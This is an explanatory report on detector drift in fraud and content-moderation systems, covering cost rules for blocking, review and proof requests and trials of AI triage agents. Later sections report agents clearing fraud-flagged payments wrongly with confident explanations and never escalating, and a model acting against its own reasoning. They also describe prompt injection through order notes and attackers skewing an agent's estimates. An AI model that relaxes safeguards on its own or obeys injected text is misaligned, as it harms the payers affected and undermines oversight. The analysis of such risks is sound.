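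A different detector, which looked for unusual transactions without having learned from labelled fraud, did get worse on the same payments. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the four periods. Some of that drop may be due to fraud becoming slightly rarer, which lowers precision. Still, an operator can't tell from a drift alarm whether her own detector has a problem.

The cause may also be a fault in the records. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them are likely to cancel. But if the software fails to match listeners to their activity, it may record zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The model's input data show the same fall in activity in both cases.

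Leest and colleagues tested two ways to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. One assumes that the subscribers have changed, and the other that only the records have. When the subscribers had changed, the first method's estimate was wrong by 0.01 and the second's by 0.41. When the records were faulty, the first was wrong by 0.16 and the second by 0.05. Assuming no change gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 in the two cases, both smaller than the wrong method's. If flags rise suddenly, an operator should check for blank fields before attributing the rise to customers or criminals.

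### Appeals, places and dates

Operators often have clues that take less work to gather than an audit. Successful appeals are among the best, because they come almost entirely from harmless cases. Suppose 5% of people whom the detector wrongly flags appeal and win. Successful appeals would then rise from 99 per 100,000 cases before the benign shift to 1,485 after it. If harm had risen to 36.5% instead, the number would fall to about 63, because there would be fewer harmless people to flag by mistake.

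The share of flags that appeals overturn is much less informative, since it rises only from 3.6% to 4.9%. Most flags were already false before the shift, so the share could not rise much. The raw number of successful appeals is also a weak measure, because it rises when the detector handles more cases. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that its rate of mistakes had stayed consistent in late 2025, but that the number of false positives had risen by more than 100%. The operator therefore needs the number of successful appeals per 100,000 cases.

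Appeals are useful only if people can make them and someone independent decides them. Many people who received Robodebt letters never replied, and Meta's software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video without human review. People who appeal are also not a random sample, so a rise in successful appeals is a reason to start an audit but can't replace one.

Complaints from staff and customers can arrive even earlier. Nurses at Michigan noticed the extra sepsis alerts before anyone had counted them, and Instagram users reported that the al-Aqsa hashtag was blocked while the company was still enforcing the block. Complaints are better evidence when they describe particular harmless cases, because a reviewer can check those cases. A general complaint about too many alerts shows only that the workload has grown.

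An operator can narrow down the cause of a rise in flags by working out what a known event should and should not have changed. If shopping agents caused a rise in fraud flags, the rise should have begun when those agents became available, and it should appear mainly in sessions that behave like known agents. If it also appears among customers who type and scroll as usual, there must be another cause. Timing alone does not show that the extra flags are false alarms, because the same event can also increase harm. The attacks of October 2023, for example, probably led to more hateful comments as well as more harmless comments about violence.

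Counting flags separately for each region, language or customer also helps. Suppose the benign shift affects only one customer, which supplies 1% of the cases. In every 100,000 cases from all customers, the flags from that customer rise from 28 to 305, but the total flag rate goes only from 2.8% to 3.1%, which an operator could easily miss. An audit of 30 flags from all customers would include about three from the affected one. Auditing 30 of that customer's own flags would reveal the problem, and a phone call might explain it, for example if the customer has hired testers to attack its network. A rise confined to one customer doesn't prove that the flagged cases are harmless, though, because a thief who tests stolen cards at a single shop produces the same pattern.

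## What an AI agent can do once it suspects the change

Suppose an AI agent handles the orders that a fraud detector flags because the clicking looks automated. Its operator, a payment company, assigns it to a new shop. As in the first worked example, 1% of orders are fraudulent and 80% of those look automated. Among honest orders, 2% looked automated at the shops where the builders tested the detector, but 30% do at the new shop because many customers there use shopping agents. Nobody has told the AI agent this. It has to estimate the new rate, decide what to do with flagged orders, and know which changes it may make without asking.

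### Updating the estimate

The agent can represent its estimate of the false-positive rate with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). Roughly, a counts the honest orders that looked automated and b counts those that didn't, so the estimated rate is a / (a + b). When staff confirm that more orders are honest, the agent adds each one to the matching count.

It starts from Beta(2, 98), which gives an estimate of 2% and treats the builders' test as worth 100 orders. Staff then verify 40 honest orders from the new shop, and 12 of them look automated:

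estimate = (2 + 12) / (2 + 98 + 40) = 14/140 = 10%

The likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 8, and the chance that a flagged order is fraudulent falls from 29% to 7.5%. Once staff have verified 200 honest orders, 60 of which look automated, the estimated share of honest orders that look automated is 62/300, or 21%. This is still well below the true 30% because 100 of the 300 orders come from the old shops.

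The verified orders have to come from a random sample of all the shop's orders. The detector flags only orders that look automated, so if the agent counted only the orders in its queue, every honest one would look automated and the estimate would climb towards 100%. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity is still 80%. The agent can't check this with the same sample, because 200 random orders would include only about two fraudulent ones.

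### When to discount old data

Adding the counts together makes sense if the old and new orders come from populations with the same rate. If the new shop's customers are different, the old orders pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. If the old orders were counted at full weight, the estimate would not reach 29% until staff had verified about 2,700 honest orders.

The agent can reduce this effect by multiplying both starting counts by a discount factor. A factor of 0.1 turns Beta(2, 98) into Beta(0.2, 9.8), so the old test has only the weight of ten orders. To ignore the old data completely, the agent could start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

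| Weight given to the old data | Estimate after 12 of 40 | Estimate after 60 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10% | 21% |
| One tenth | 24% | 29% |
| None | 31% | 30% |

Discounting the old data does harm when nothing has changed. If only one of the 40 honest orders had looked automated, the estimated share of honest orders that look automated would be 2.1% with the old data and 4.8% without them. The agent would then cut the likelihood ratio from 37 to 17 because of a single order.

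The agent should therefore first check whether the new sample is plausible if the old data still apply. If the rate follows the Beta(2, 98) distribution from the old data, the chance of finding exactly 12 automated orders among 40 is about 0.00000066. If the old data don't apply and every rate is equally likely, each count from 0 to 40 has a chance of 1 in 41, or 0.024. The sample is about 37,000 times as likely in the second case. Even if only one new shop in 100 differs from the old ones, the odds that this one does are about 370 to 1. A sample with one automated order in 40 would have been 12 times as likely if the old data did apply.

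Designers have little published evidence on how heavily an agent should discount the warning sign. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on the use of language models in fraud detection and investigation, and only one focused on drift.

### When blocking is worth its cost

A better estimate doesn't tell the agent what to do with a flagged order. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The earlier comparison for chatbot filters follows from this rule. If p is the chance that the order is fraudulent, C the cost of blocking an honest order and L the loss from passing a fraudulent one, blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C < p × L, which rearranges to

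p > C / (C + L)

If blocking an honest order costs the shop $20 in lost profit and goodwill, and passing a fraudulent one costs $180 (both figures are invented), the agent should block only if p is above 20/200, or 10%. At the old shops p was 29%, so blocking was right. After the first 40 verified orders the agent puts p at 7.5%, so it should stop blocking. This is the right decision, even though the agent still greatly underestimates the false-positive rate.

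The costs can also differ from order to order. In a card-fraud example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, they depend on the amount of each transaction. At the new shop's true precision of 2.6%, blocking would be worthwhile only for orders where a fraud would cost more than about $740. That threshold would be higher if blocking a large honest order cost more than $20.

### When review or a request for proof is cheaper

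The agent can also hand the order to a person. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for this: hand a case over when even the best automatic decision has a higher expected cost than the handover. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest of the three options when

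R / L < p < 1 − R / C

At $3 a review, this range runs from 1.7% to 85%, so it includes flagged orders at both the old shops and the new one.

Another possibility is to ask the customer for proof, for instance by confirming the payment in her bank's app. Suppose this costs each honest customer 50 cents' worth of time, 5% of them give up on the order, and 20% of thieves manage to supply the proof. For every 100,000 orders, the cost of applying one action to all flagged orders would be:

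| Action | At the old shops | At the new shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block | $39,600 | $594,000 |
| Pass | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Review | $8,340 | $91,500 |
| Ask for proof | $31,770 | $73,350 |

Passing the flagged orders costs the same at the old shops and the new one, because it lets through 800 fraudulent orders in each case. Review is the cheapest option at the old shops. Asking for proof is cheaper at the new shop, because it has eleven times as many flagged orders to review and nearly all the customers are honest.

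This ranking depends on how accurate reviewers are and how many customers respond. If reviewers miss 20% of the frauds and wrongly block 5% of the honest orders, review at the new shop costs $150,000, slightly more than passing everything. The shop may also have too few reviewers for 30,500 orders. Asking for proof costs more than passing everything if more than about 17% of honest customers don't respond. In Robodebt's pilots, about 60% of recipients never made contact.

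### Comparing the responses

Blocking, passing, reviewing and asking for proof are decisions about individual orders. The operator can also change the detector or the rules around it.

| Response | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | A graded score and verified harmless cases from the new population | More missed harm if harmless and harmful scores overlap |
| Second signal | Evidence that is rare among harmless cases with the feature | Missed harm when the signal is absent |
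| New category | A way to recognise the new group, and labelled cases from it | Separate rules to maintain, and offenders who pose as members |
| Credentials | A trusted body to issue them and a way to check them | Exclusion of honest people who have none, and misuse of stolen ones |
| Milder action | A way to delay, limit or question a case without blocking it | Inconvenience for many harmless people, and some missed harm |
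| Switching off | Somebody with the authority to do it, and ideally another safeguard | All the harm that only this detector would have stopped |

The fastest options are to take a milder action or switch the detector off, because neither requires new data. Switching it off makes sense when it was contributing little, as at Michigan. In the shop example, this would save $450,000 per 100,000 orders compared with continued blocking, but asking for proof would save more.

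Automated clicking is a yes/no feature, so a new threshold can't help. A second signal could help if its likelihood ratio among orders that already look automated is at least 4.1, enough to raise the chance of fraud from 2.6% to the 10% at which blocking pays. A signal that barely reaches that ratio isn't worth much effort, because it saves little money. For example, a delivery address that the customer has never used before would just qualify if it appeared in 60% of the fraudulent automated orders and 14% of the honest ones, but blocking only those orders and passing the rest would cost $140,760, hardly less than passing everything. If the signal appeared in only 2% of the honest automated orders, the cost would fall to $69,480, less than asking every flagged customer for proof.

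New categories and credentials take longest to set up, because categories require labelled cases and credentials require cooperation from outside organisations. But with them, automation can remain good evidence against everyone else. If the shop can recognise honest shopping agents and only 2% of its other honest orders look automated, an automated order that isn't from a recognised agent still has a likelihood ratio of about 40.

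### Offenders who copy a tolerated feature

The cost rule treats the chance of fraud as independent of how the shop responds. But if the shop stops blocking automated orders, thieves have a reason to automate more of theirs. In the example, blocking would become worthwhile again if fraudulent orders that look automated rose from 800 to more than 3,300.

*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, warns that fraud networks use technology to "adapt quickly", but doesn't measure how quickly. Gabani found that studies of language models in fraud detection usually left out adversarial tests, so those studies don't show how quickly fraud networks adapt either.

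The risk that thieves will adapt is a good reason to make the tolerance temporary, but it doesn't justify blocking every automated order, which already costs four times as much as letting the existing thieves through. The shop can send a random share of automated orders to reviewers, so that thieves can't count on getting through and the shop will notice if fraud increases. It can also limit the tolerance to customers who have something harder to copy than automated clicking, such as a long payment history.

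Offenders may also try to manipulate the agent's estimate by submitting harmless cases that show the feature. At one of the old shops, an attacker would need to add about 5,200 harmless automated orders to every 100,000 orders to lower the chance that an automated order is fraudulent to 10%. At a shop with only 1,000 orders, about 52 would be enough. Discounting old data makes this easier, because the estimate then depends on a small number of recent orders. Placing real orders costs money, but sending harmless emails or chatbot requests costs almost nothing. Before trusting the new estimate, the agent should check whether the harmless cases come from many established customers or from a few new accounts.

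More directly, an attacker could write instructions to the agent in an order note or delivery address. Gabani lists this attack, known as prompt injection, among the main risks of giving language models such work. The agent should therefore treat text in an order as evidence about the order, and never as permission to change a rule.

### How much time triage agents save

AI agents already investigate alerts in banks and in security operations centres. Many trials measure mainly how much time the agents save. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, Crosman (2026) reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time spent researching alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* says that trials in Hong Kong cut the time spent preparing reports on suspicious transactions by 30%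 to 80%. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou report in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* that an AI agent reduced the time spent on eight alerts at a university's security centre by about 40%. Two of the researchers handled each alert both with and without the agent. Their published times add up to a reduction of 36%, but the reduction was 56% on the four alerts they had already worked through by hand and 4% on the four they started with the agent. The overall figure is fair because they alternated the order, but it comes from very few alerts.

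Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reported that analysts who used one vendor's agent in simulated investigations were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate than those without it.

The most rigorous trial is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's study of its own product. It randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without an agent that sorts emails that staff report as possible phishing. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute, mostly because they didn't have to read the emails the agent had judged harmless. The figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the study's 93 emails. If its precision and sensitivity were both 80% and a fifth of the emails were phishing, the gain would be about threefold.

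To see how analysts responded to mistakes, Bono deliberately gave them some wrong verdicts. When the agent wrongly labeled phishing emails harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that people need not review emails the agent labels harmless, since they tend to agree with it. But analysts still caught 54% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared, and nobody would have caught these if the agent had closed the cases itself.

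### What agents get wrong

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 security alerts, half of which were real attacks. It raised no false alarms on the 50 harmless alerts, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%. At that rate, if only 1% of alerts were real attacks, about 14% of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks.

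*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on a larger and less balanced set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a staged attack. The agents all ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and had to search the network's records for evidence before closing an alert or passing it to an analyst. Each design dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

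The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that an alert was harmless. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. The researchers then built a system that has one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decide. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

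That is a large improvement, but the alerts don't test how well the system would handle a benign shift. Two detection rules, both triggered by web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. In this sample, forwarding every alert from those two rules would have caught slightly more attacks than the new system, with no false alarms. On a network where broken links cause the same errors, harmless alerts would look much more like the attacks.

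Sanctions screening offers a better test, because most flagged customers are innocent people whose names resemble a listed person's. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, used 12,200 invented customers to compare three open models with a simple rule that cleared a customer only if their date of birth conflicted with the listed person's. The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. The models did better because they could recognise that two similar names were different, but they also cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people whom the screening had flagged. The rule cleared none, after Huyut excluded 21 customers with wrongly generated dates of birth. One model sometimes cleared customers, contradicting its own written reasoning that they should be passed on. Huyut recommends using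 such models only after a fixed date check, and passing on every case with a doubtful name.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, provides the most direct evidence on agents that relax a detector's decisions. An agent running the open model Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 simulated payments for which a fraud classifier gave uncertain results. The agent was right about 39 of them, while applying the classifier's cut-off would have given the right answer for 43. The agent overruled the classifier eight times, always to clear a payment classified as fraudulent, and six of those decisions were wrong. It gave a coherent explanation each time. It could have passed cases to a person but never did.

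Sixty cases is a small sample. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 are no longer current models, so newer agents may well make fewer of these mistakes. How much context an agent has also matters. Elastic, a software company, reports that its triage agents were right only about 60% of the time when they saw little beyond the current alert.

These trials don't show how an agent would respond if a feature became common among harmless cases partway through. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) comes closest, because it tests a system for detecting illicit cryptocurrency transactions on a later period than the one it was built on. On a deliberately difficult set, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, so it barely told them apart. Replacing the language model that directed the investigation with a fixed procedure gave the same result. According to Retail Banker International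 (2026), Britain's financial regulator is testing AI in live use, including for detecting money laundering, and its assessment is due in early 2027.

### Who may change the detector

Because an agent can be mistaken or manipulated, it is safest for the agent to propose a change and a person to approve it. The proposal should include the verified cases and how the agent chose them, the old and new estimates, the expected loss from each option and an expiry date for the change. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar format for individual money-laundering alerts. Each recommendation comes with cited evidence, a level of uncertainty and a note of any missing information that could change it, and an investigator remains responsible for the decision.

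Regulators also expect people to remain responsible. The HKMA holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for its AI systems, including how they manage drift and excessive reliance on AI. Huyut notes that from July 2027 EU law will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. That rule doesn't cover changes to a detector, but an agent that relaxed one by itself could affect thousands of these decisions.

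The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the US rules that had applied since 2011. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not an AI agent that proposes changes to that model.

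Approval is only useful if the person checks the evidence. Bono's analysts were much more likely to miss phishing after seeing the agent's wrong verdict, and a manager who reads a confident proposal may make a similar mistake. As a precaution, someone could check a few of the cases without knowing the agent's conclusion. A second agent could also challenge the proposal first, as in Tsegai and colleagues' system.

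Waiting for approval also costs money. If the new shop takes 30 days to receive 100,000 orders, blocking the flagged ones costs $15,000 a day more than passing them, so a week's delay costs $105,000. Passing flagged orders at a shop where nothing has changed costs about $3,500 a day. On these figures, letting the agent stop blocking without approval would save money even if its suspicion were correct only about one time in five. If a missed fraud cost $700 instead of $180, the agent would have to be right 94% of the time.

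Even the first calculation is too favourable to the agent, because it assumes that the agent's mistakes are accidental. If thieves have manipulated the estimate, they will send far more fraudulent orders once the agent stops blocking them. For a chatbot that screens requests about biological weapons, a single missed case could outweigh all the savings, so the agent should not be able to relax the filter.

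The operator can avoid much of the delay by approving a milder action in advance. In the example, asking for proof costs less than blocking, both at the old shops and at the new one. The agent could therefore switch from blocking to asking for proof as soon as it suspects a change, and leave a person to decide whether to let automated orders through unchecked.
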